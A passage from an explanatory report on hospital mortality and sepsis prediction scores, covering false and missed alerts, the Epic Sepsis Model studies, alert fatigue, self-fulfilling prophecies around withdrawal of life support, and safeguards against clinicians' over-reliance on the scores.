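False alerts make up a larger share of all alerts when the outcome is rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were going to die, the same model would produce 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, for a positive predictive value of about 7%.

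Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below repeats the first example, and the other rows use invented but realistic figures for the same model.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Deaths without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% | 45 | 190 | 19% | 5 |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
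| High | 60% | 96% | 30 | 38 | 44% | 20 |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one flags five more of the patients who die and 95 more who survive, or 19 false alerts for each extra correct one. That may be worthwhile if each alert prompts a nurse to check on the patient, but not if it prompts a transfer to intensive care.

Hospital data show the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed cases. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a sepsis model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, and stored its scores without showing them to clinicians. Of 198,494 visits, 5,832 involved sepsis. A threshold that caught 82% of these cases had a positive predictive value of 11%, and a stricter one that caught 60% had a positive predictive value of 20%.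 By those figures, the stricter threshold would cut the number of flagged visits from about 42,000 to 17,500 and raise the number of missed cases from about 1,000 to 2,300. At every threshold, at least half of the flagged patients did not have sepsis.

These tables count each patient once, but many models recalculate the score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) counted both ways at three Boston-area hospitals. They found 6 false alerts for each correct one when they counted patients, and 24 when they checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

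Many hospitals therefore mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suspect that early false alerts silenced later alerts that would have come nearer the onset of sepsis. The harm to patients might be smaller than this suggests, because a nurse who responded to the first alert may already be watching the patient closely.

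### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented alert errors come from a sepsis warning, so they are indirect evidence about mortality scores. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic medical record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical center. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

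Clinicians promptly gave antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients the model flagged. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received them promptly, and the hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. A model trained on Epic's definition learns to predict when doctors will recognize sepsis, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet recognized it.

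A later study of 77,000 patients supported this criticism. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.87 when the researchers included predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have been detecting the doctors' own suspicions from their orders.

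Two Houston emergency departments had similar trouble with the first version in 2023. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours. In about half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after the sepsis began. They report a six-hour sensitivity of 14.7%, but this excludes cases in which the alert came too early or too late. Including those cases lowers it to about 10%.

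In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which combines many decision trees and which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 visits to four American health systems, all of which had retrained the new one.

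| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, and it still ranked patients well (0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers used only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. The 2021 results are therefore out of date for the new version, but they still apply to many hospitals. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organizations had the old version and 95 had the new one.

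False alerts remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. The score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold.

Neither the four-system study nor the one at Mass General Brigham measured whether patients benefited. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that linked the Epic model to fewer deaths. It identified cases from billing codes and compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. If staff had become more aware of sepsis and were diagnosing milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even without better care.

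A mortality model avoids the dispute over definitions because death is unambiguous, but its predictions too can depend on orders that doctors placed because they already suspected a problem.

### Acting on an alert when no action was needed

A false mortality alert might lead to unnecessary blood tests, a wasted intensive care bed, or a frightening conversation with a patient who will recover. No one knows how often this happens. The closest evidence that an alert can harm patients comes from a randomized trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

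*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half of them, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's chart. It reported only that the patient had a kidney injury, which a blood test had already shown, and linked to a menu of low-risk tests. It did not recommend a treatment.

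Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had died, started dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. The death rate was 8.9% in both groups. The results differed between hospitals, however:

| Hospitals | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
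| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |

There are some reasons to take the difference seriously. Before the alerts began at either non-teaching hospital, Wilson and colleagues had decided to analyze each hospital separately. The death rate without alerts at those two hospitals matched the rate from two years before the trial, so an unusually low death rate in the comparison group does not explain the difference.

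There are also good reasons to doubt that the alerts caused deaths. The researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals from six, and a rough correction for that many comparisons raises the p-value for deaths from 0.003 to about 0.045. Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered the relative risk to 1.58. If the alerts did kill patients at two hospitals, they may also have saved some at the other four, where there were fewer deaths with alerts than without.

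Wilson and colleagues could not determine how the alerts would have caused harm. Clinicians ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without. Too much fluid can be dangerous, but fluids did not explain the deaths, and neither did medications, kidney consultations or the number of other alerts. The researchers suggest that the pop-ups may have distracted clinicians from more important problems or made them feel pressure to do something unnecessary. They call the finding hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

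Other studies of kidney alerts are inconclusive. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the kidney injury and more dialysis, but not with lower mortality. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a 2015 trial also found more dialysis among surgical patients whose doctors received alerts.

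The trial is relevant to mortality dashboards, although its alert was not a mortality score and was nearly always correct. An ethics board let the researchers enroll patients without consent, partly because an alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare. Hospitals can easily assume the same about a mortality score that only provides information. But if a correct alert that recommends no treatment might harm patients, hospitals can't assume that a less accurate one is safe.

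Checking a patient after a false alert takes staff time even when the check is harmless. If each check took ten minutes, the 95 false alerts in the first example would take about 16 hours. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, a cost analysis of mortality prediction in intensive care, assumes that clinicians reassess falsely flagged patients but assigns no separate cost to that work.

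### Ignoring alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to disregard alerts, including important ones, because there are so many of them. Researchers have measured it in working clinicians, though mostly for drug warnings, reminders and vital-sign alarms.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Overloaded clinicians may have trouble picking out the informative alerts, or clinicians may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. At that rate, clinicians who accepted 50% of alerts when there was one per visit would accept about 17% when there were four. Patients who set off many alerts tend to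 have more complicated illnesses, so the number of alerts may not be the only cause of the decline.

Ward monitoring is closer to mortality prediction. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from vital-sign monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some staff ignored or switched off alarms that could have indicated deterioration.

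Sepsis alerts often don't change care either. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study in which 180 nurses and 107 other clinicians, such as doctors, evaluated 362 alerts. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the other clinicians said an alert had led them to change the patient's care. Some may have changed nothing because they were already treating the sepsis, rather than because of alert fatigue.

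Bad timing, like inaccuracy, can lead staff to dismiss alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a chart for another reason. Some said useless alerts didn't tire them because they had stopped relying on those alerts.

Clinicians reasonably discount alerts that are usually wrong, but they can't tell which alerts are correct, so they discount those too. A stricter threshold could then help more patients even though it flags fewer of the ones who will die. If staff responded to half the alerts at the middle threshold in the earlier table and 80% at the high one, they would reach 20 of the 50 dying patients at the middle threshold and 24 at the high one. These response rates are invented, and a hospital would need to measure its own. No published study seems to have measured how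 responses to a mortality score change as false alerts accumulate.

### Taking silence as reassurance

False reassurance occurs when a clinician watches a patient less closely because the patient has no alert. In the first example, unflagged patients do have a lower risk of death, with only 10 of 865 dying (1.2%, compared with 5% overall). But those 10 are a fifth of all the deaths, and a nurse who skips unflagged patients will miss them.

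The evidence for this response is mostly indirect. *Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management* summarizes a review of 23 articles on early warning scores, the simple points systems that nurses use on wards. It reports evidence that nurses rely heavily on the scores rather than on assessing the patient. Observers in *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, however, found that nurses often talked about patients who worried them despite a low score, and that high scores did not always concern them. Neither finding shows how often a missing alert delays treatment.

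The sepsis evaluation in Houston cannot show whether the absence of an alert misled clinicians, because the researchers counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Clinicians had therefore ordered both in all 3,180 emergency visits that involved sepsis but no alert. A patient whose doctor felt reassured by the lack of an alert and never treated her would not be in the data.

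A missing alert can also mean there is no usable score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new model's scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria during that hour, so they had no reliable prediction beforehand. A dashboard that leaves the space blank or colors it green could make such a patient look safe, so displaying "No score yet" would be clearer.

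Researchers could measure false reassurance by randomly assigning wards to have the display or not, while the model scores patients on every ward. They would then compare how quickly staff respond to patients who deteriorate without ever crossing the alert threshold. Slower responses on the wards with the display would be direct evidence that staff are falsely reassured when no alert appears.

### Would a list of reasons help?

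Some deployed systems, such as CONCERN, show reasons for their warnings, but no published evaluation seems to have compared a deployed alert with and without its reasons. Few evaluations have measured effects on care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* includes 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, only three of which measured more than accuracy.

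Reasons could plausibly help staff dismiss some false alerts more quickly. If the main reason is a heart rate of 190 and the sensor has slipped off, the nurse can simply fix the sensor. The benefit may be small, though, because most false alerts concern patients who do have worrying measurements. Suppose that reasons let staff correctly dismiss a fifth of the 95 false alerts but also lead them to dismiss 2 of the 40 correct ones. Staff would respond to 114 alerts, of which 38 were correct. The positive predictive value would rise only from 30% to 33%, and two more dying patients would get no response.

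Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive care clinicians, who didn't expect explanations to save them many checks. Twelve said that an explained alert should prompt them to review the patient in light of everything else they knew. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because working out what was wrong was the staff's job. These are opinions about a prototype, but they suggest that explanations might be more useful for deciding what to examine than for deciding whether to see the patient.

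Explanations could either reduce or worsen alert fatigue. Healthcare professionals in *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* gave frequent false alerts and opaque algorithms as reasons for distrusting sepsis warnings. Listing the reasons for an alert makes the algorithm less opaque, but it doesn't reduce false alerts, and it gives busy nurses more to read each time. Clinicians in Rahman and colleagues' study wanted short, optional explanations and warned that too many false alerts would erode their trust.

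Listing the reasons for each alert can't prevent false reassurance about patients who have no alert, because doctors see no reasons for those patients. A dashboard that explains every patient's score could help a little. A doctor who opened it for an unflagged patient might notice that the score relied on yesterday's blood test, but without an alert she would need some other reason to open it.

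## Can a trusted mortality prediction make itself come true?

Doctors can recognize a false alert when the patient survives. But if they give a patient less treatment because her mortality score is high, she may die for lack of it, and her death will look like a correct prediction in the hospital's records. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, which *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes as a prediction that "somehow brings about its own truth".

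### From one prediction to the next model

A hypothetical hospital treats 1,000 patients with severe pneumonia, half of them frail. With full treatment, 40% of the frail patients and 20% of the others die. Without intensive care, 70% of the frail patients would die. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts a 40% risk of death for the frail patients and 20% for the others. Then beds run short, and doctors reserve intensive care for patients with a predicted risk below 30%.

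| | Everyone gets full treatment | Doctors act on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 500 frail patients | 200 (40%) | 350 (70%) |
| Deaths among 500 other patients | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| All deaths | 300 | 450 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.62 | 0.75 |

With 150 more deaths, the model appears to have improved. It now ranks patients better because a larger share of the deaths are among patients with high scores and a larger share of the survivors have low scores.

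A hospital that checked calibration would find that 70% of frail patients were dying, not the predicted 40%. It might conclude that the model had underestimated their risk and retrain it on the newer records. The new model would predict 70% and would be accurate as long as doctors kept withholding intensive care. The newer records would include no frail patients who got full treatment, so nobody could learn from them that 30 of every 100 frail patients were dying unnecessarily.

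*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with failing lungs and a past stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient dies without it. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients. If ECMO had meanwhile improved enough to save them, the hospital would not find out.

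The loop can occur without a formal rule. If doctors in the pneumonia example limited treatment for only a third of the frail patients, 50% of the frail patients would die instead of 40%. More patients would die if the doctors trusted the score more, and the model would look better as a result.

Showing the reasons for the score wouldn't expose the problem, because a feature list can't show how much of the risk comes from frailty and how much from how the hospital treats frail patients. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia project had the opposite cause, extra treatment, which made a dangerous condition look safe.

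### A proof that harm can improve the AUROC

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this can happen. Their setting is deliberately simple, with one treatment that patients either get or don't get, one yes-or-no outcome, and one yes-or-no patient feature, such as frailty. Before the hospital uses the model, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat one group but not the other, depending on whether the prediction is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

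They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes than before. They prove that if treatment never makes the outcome worse and doctors reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the model is always self-fulfilling. If doctors used to treat everyone, and the treatment helps the patients who no longer get it, the model is also harmful. These results hold however well the model ranked patients beforehand, so testing it on old records from more hospitals can't rule out the harm.

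This happens because only one group's treatment changes. If patients with a poor prognosis lose a helpful treatment, their outcomes get worse while everyone else's stay the same. The wider gap makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

A rising AUROC can also accompany a benefit, depending on what doctors did before and how they use the score:

| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
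|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Low-risk patients only | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Low-risk patients only | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | High-risk patients only | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | High-risk patients only | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues use radiotherapy for end-stage cancer to illustrate how a prediction model can cause harm. Fast-growing tumors shorten survival, but they also respond better to radiation. A center that reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival therefore withholds it from those it would help most. In their simulations, models could be harmful even without extreme treatment effects, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

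Calibration is no better as a test of whether a model helps patients. The team also proves that if a model is well calibrated on the old records and stays so after deployment, it has either left treatment unchanged or changed only treatment that does not affect outcomes. The retrained pneumonia model, for example, stays well calibrated because it leaves a harmful practice unchanged.

These proofs show that a model can be accurate after deployment and still cause harm, but they don't show how often harm occurs. Real doctors didn't treat all patients alike before they had a model, and real models use many features. The researchers leave those cases to future work and don't recommend their table as a routine test for new models.

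### Evidence from withdrawal of life support

Neurologists worried about self-fulfilling predictions before hospitals had machine-learning scores. After a severe brain injury, life support may keep a patient alive while doctors estimate the chance of recovery. If the doctors think recovery is very unlikely, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient usually dies. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. Such decisions are strongly associated with a doctor's belief that the patient is unlikely to survive.

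*Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies* (Becker, 2001) studied 87 patients with bleeding in the brain. Doctors had withdrawn support from 23 of the 30 who died. Once the statistical model included withdrawal, no other variable helped to predict the outcome. This is weaker evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy than it seems, because withdrawal is almost always followed by death and would dominate the model even if doctors had withdrawn support only from patients who were certain to die.

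Studies of patients who received full support are more informative. UMEM Educational Pearls, an emergency medicine teaching site, summarizes a 2015 study by Morgenstern and coworkers of 109 such patients with brain hemorrhage. Within 30 days, 20.2% had died, about 30 percentage points fewer than a standard score predicted. Some of that gap may be due to selection, since 148 other patients received early do-not-resuscitate orders and may have been sicker in ways the score misses. At an English hospital, survival after brain hemorrhage improved when staff introduced a standard set of early treatments. *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* (Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues, 2021) links the improvement to fewer do-not-resuscitate orders in the first 24 hours.

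The largest body of evidence concerns coma after cardiac arrest. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, examined 2,391 patients at one American center. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support or from organ failure or another arrest, so nobody could know whether they would have recovered. The team asked 38 international experts to review these cases and estimate each patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued.

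At least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more for 63.8% of these patients, but every expert who reviewed the case agreed on this for only 15.9%. At least one expert saw a 10% chance for 14.2% of the patients, and all agreed on that for just 18 people. The experts therefore thought that most of these patients would have died or never woken anyway. However, they knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawing life support is common, so their pessimism may be partly self-fulfilling.

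Timing is another concern. A quarter of the patients who were taken off life support because of a poor neurological prognosis were taken off within 37 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

Deaths after withdrawal of life support are a serious problem for training models because no one can know whether those patients would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) compared ten ways of handling these unknown outcomes, such as counting each death as a failure to recover or using the experts' estimates. It used records from 2,676 cardiac arrest patients, 61.7% of whom had died after withdrawal. The resulting models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while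 another predicted more than 10%, and the usual accuracy tests could not show which was right.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, found the same problem in a similar group of patients. They warn that a model that counts every withdrawal of treatment as a bad outcome largely learns when doctors used to stop treatment. Their own model generally became less accurate for patients with known outcomes as it more closely matched experts' estimates of what would have happened if treatment had continued, so developers can't just choose the model that scores best on patients with known outcomes.

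Sanders (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, matched head-injury patients who died after withdrawal to similar patients whose treatment continued. Of 56 matched patients followed for six months, 31 died. More than 30% of the survivors, or roughly one in seven of the 56, regained at least partial independence. Matching can't account for everything doctors saw at the bedside, so the patients whose treatment was withdrawn may have had worse prospects. On the other hand, six months may be too early to judge recovery. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) describes a study in which more than a third of patients who were fully dependent at three months were at least partly independent by two years.

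There is also evidence that careful prognosis works. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 German patients who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and kept life support for at least four weeks. Nobody with two or more unfavorable test results within 14 days had a good outcome a year later. Single signs were less reliable, since 5 of 29 patients who later did well had absent eye reflexes in the first week. Only 33 patients had good outcomes, so the true false-positive rate for two bad results could still be around 10%. These findings support waiting and combining several tests, but they don't justify withdrawing life support because of one early score.

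### When a warning prevents the death

In the pneumonia example, a trusted score could also prevent deaths it predicts. Suppose that the hospital had not been giving frail patients intensive care, so 70% of them died. The model flags them, doctors start treating them fully, and the death rate falls to 40%. This change saves 150 lives but lowers the score's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.62.

Balcarcel and colleagues call such a model a victim of its own success. In their example, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give her fluids and a steroid, and her blood pressure doesn't drop, so the correct warning looks like a false alarm. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might switch it off.

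In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) used a published model to simulate how treating flagged patients affects the model's measured performance. They assumed that clinicians treated some of the flagged patients who had originally gone untreated, and that the treatment sometimes prevented the bad outcome. The model's predictions stayed the same, but its measured AUROC fell as treatment became more common and more effective. In further simulations, raising the probability of treatment by 0.16 left the measured positive predictive value about 65% below its true value.

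Retraining can then undo the benefit. A new model may learn that frail patients are at lower risk and stop flagging them, although their risk fell only because of the flags. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises a related concern about a Scottish score. General practitioners could already see the previous version's scores and may have acted on them, which could affect the data for the next version.

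People can also excuse a poor model by claiming that clinicians acted on its warnings and prevented the outcomes it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that effective treatment might help explain weak results like those of the Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan. That explanation can't account for the many false sepsis alerts at Mass General Brigham, because clinicians there never saw the scores.

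### When less treatment is what the patient wants

Calling less treatment harmful assumes that a longer life is the goal. When a score prompts a conversation about patients' wishes, as in the Penn oncology trial, some patients may choose less treatment and die sooner. A model that predicts survival would then count as harmful by van Amsterdam and colleagues' definition, even if all the patients got the care they wanted.

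People who study self-fulfilling predictions accept that letting a patient die can be reasonable. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after cardiac arrest, whose doctors expect an extremely poor quality of life if he wakes at all. It calls letting him die potentially "a highly reasonable decision", but adds that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will learn from the mistake. Elmer and colleagues also write that families can appropriately choose to withdraw life support when recovery is possible, for example because the patient would not have accepted the likely disability.

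The reply is persuasive only if the patient based her choice on the right number. Suppose a frail patient with pneumonia would accept intensive care if her risk of dying were 40%, but not if it were 70%. Her doctor reads 70% from the retrained model, and she declines. Everyone has respected her wishes, but 70% is her risk without intensive care, and she also needed to know her risk with it.

She can't learn this from a dashboard that shows one risk without showing which treatment it assumes. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that estimate the outcome under each treatment option. Ideally, developers would build these models with data from randomized trials. With ordinary records, they have to assume that the data include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. That assumption is hard to defend when a doctor's bedside impression matters so much.

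### What deployed scores have shown, and how to detect the effect

The trials of deployed mortality scores have not shown patients dying because doctors gave up on them too early, but this is only mildly reassuring. In REVEAL-HF and the Maastricht trial, doctors hardly changed their treatment, so the scores could not have caused such deaths. The electrocardiogram alert was associated with fewer deaths, and any distortion there would probably make the model look less accurate than it is. The Penn team's end-of-life results compare the care of patients who died, so they can't show whether the reminders changed the number of deaths.

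The main mortality results in the CONCERN evaluation left out patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, and those in the CHARTwatch evaluation left out palliative patients. Both evaluations could therefore have missed patients whose doctors gave up on them too soon.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomized trial the best test, with some caregivers randomly chosen to see the score and others not. If the model also calculated scores for the second group's patients without showing them, researchers could compare patients with equally high scores in both groups. They should count every death, including those after a do-not-resuscitate order, and record which treatments doctors limited and what the patients wanted. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a death that followed a patient's wish to limit treatment for harm caused by showing the score, or mistake such harm for a respected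 wish.

Such a trial would have to be large. If the score led doctors to limit treatment for one in ten of the frail patients in the example, their death rate would rise from 40% to 43%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 4,200 high-risk patients in each group, and more to allow for clustering. A change in how often doctors limit treatment would be much easier to detect and could serve as an early warning.

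After adopting a score, a hospital could still hide it from clinicians for a random sample of patients, to measure how accurate the model is when nobody acts on it. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes ethically difficult once clinicians rely on the score. They propose estimating how much the treatment prompted by the score changes outcomes, then using that estimate to correct the accuracy figures. The correction worked well in their simulations, but it needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect. It also assumes that each patient gets one prediction and that the score influences care only through alerts, so it doesn't fit a dashboard that shows a continuously updated risk trajectory.

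*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would weaken the loop but can't replace missing information. If doctors limit treatment for nearly all frail patients, the few who still get full treatment will probably be unusual, and a model that learns mostly from them may be wrong about the rest.

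## Which safeguards against over-reliance work?

A doctor who limits treatment because of a wrong score may never learn that it was wrong, so safeguards have to work before she decides. Designers have proposed several, such as asking the doctor for her own estimate first or hiding scores that are probably wrong, but researchers have tested few on clinicians and apparently none on a mortality score. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgment by 26%, an effect large enough to justify more testing.

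### Deciding before seeing the score

In the simplest design, the doctor records her own estimate or plan before the screen shows the score. She has to read the patient's record without the score influencing her, and if the score then differs from her estimate, she knows there is a disagreement to explain. A doctor who sees a score of 60% first may instead read the record looking for reasons why the risk is 60%.

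A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick judgment so that people think more carefully. Such measures originated in fields like medicine and aviation and include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

The experiment that made the idea popular in AI research, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested it on meal choices rather than medical decisions. With an AI's help, 199 people chose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing suggestions with explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy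 effortful thinking.

In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and coworkers ran a test closer to clinical practice, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower.

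So deciding first seems to weaken the influence of all advice, good and bad. Whether that helps depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it is right about 85 of 100 patients. If deciding first prevents three errors among the 15 patients the model gets wrong but causes five among the other 85, doctors make two more errors overall. At the same rates, deciding first would reduce errors only if the model were right less than about 77% of the time.

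Many of the experiments with clinicians asked for an unaided judgment first, mostly to measure reliance rather than reduce it, and had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists had judged every image alone weeks earlier, but the model's estimate still influenced their final answer nearly as much as their own first estimate did. They had probably forgotten most of their first answers, so this is weak evidence about doctors who see the advice just after recording their own judgment.

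A score that doctors see only after making a plan may change nothing. The emergency doctors in Maastricht saw the score in this order, and they changed one plan in 644. This order also suits some dashboards better than others. An oncologist can write down an estimate before a weekly list appears, but a nurse who glances at a wall monitor every 15 minutes never makes a judgment independent of the last score she saw.

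Having doctors decide before they see the score is useful even if it doesn't change anyone's mind, because it leaves a record of what they thought without the model. A hospital can use that record to count how often the score led doctors to abandon a correct judgment.

### Showing how uncertain the score is

A mortality score of 40% reflects uncertainty about whether the patient will die, but it doesn't show how precise the estimate is. If 4 of 10 similar past patients died, the 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 17% to 69%. If 400 of 1,000 died, it runs from about 37% to 43%. A doctor whose threshold for discussing intensive care is 30% can rely much more on the second estimate, but a dashboard that shows only "40%" makes the two look the same.

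There is little evidence that showing a model's confidence or a range of estimates reduces over-reliance. In the skin-cancer experiment by Xu and colleagues, the display included the model's stated confidence, and lay people's accuracy still fell by 14.6 percentage points when the model was wrong. Everyone saw the confidence figure, though, so accuracy might have fallen further without it. The oncologists who read written cases saw ranges, such as 18 to 24 months, but no comparison group saw a single-number estimate.

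A range also reflects only some kinds of error. It can widen when the training data included few similar patients, but it normally won't widen because a laboratory value is out of date or because the developers duplicated the records of patients who died, which raised every estimate. A badly calibrated model can give a narrow range around the wrong number, and a doctor may trust that more than a percentage with no range.

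### Withholding predictions that are probably wrong

Another safeguard is selective prediction, in which a model shows its prediction only when it is likely to be right and otherwise leaves the decision to the clinician. Researchers have mostly evaluated this in simulations that combine the model's answers on some cases with clinicians' unaided answers on the rest. These simulations assume that clinicians who know the model has withheld a prediction will decide as they would if there were no model.

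Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, the same condition as in the 2023 heat-map study by some of the same researchers. For each patient, the clinicians judged which, if any, of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing. They also decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the respective standard treatments.

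Each clinician judged three cases without a model and then six with one. The model scored each condition from 0 to 100, with 50 dividing unlikely from likely. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see only some. The second group saw the message "the model **defers** to you" in place of each withheld score. In three of the six cases, at least one score was wrong or withheld.

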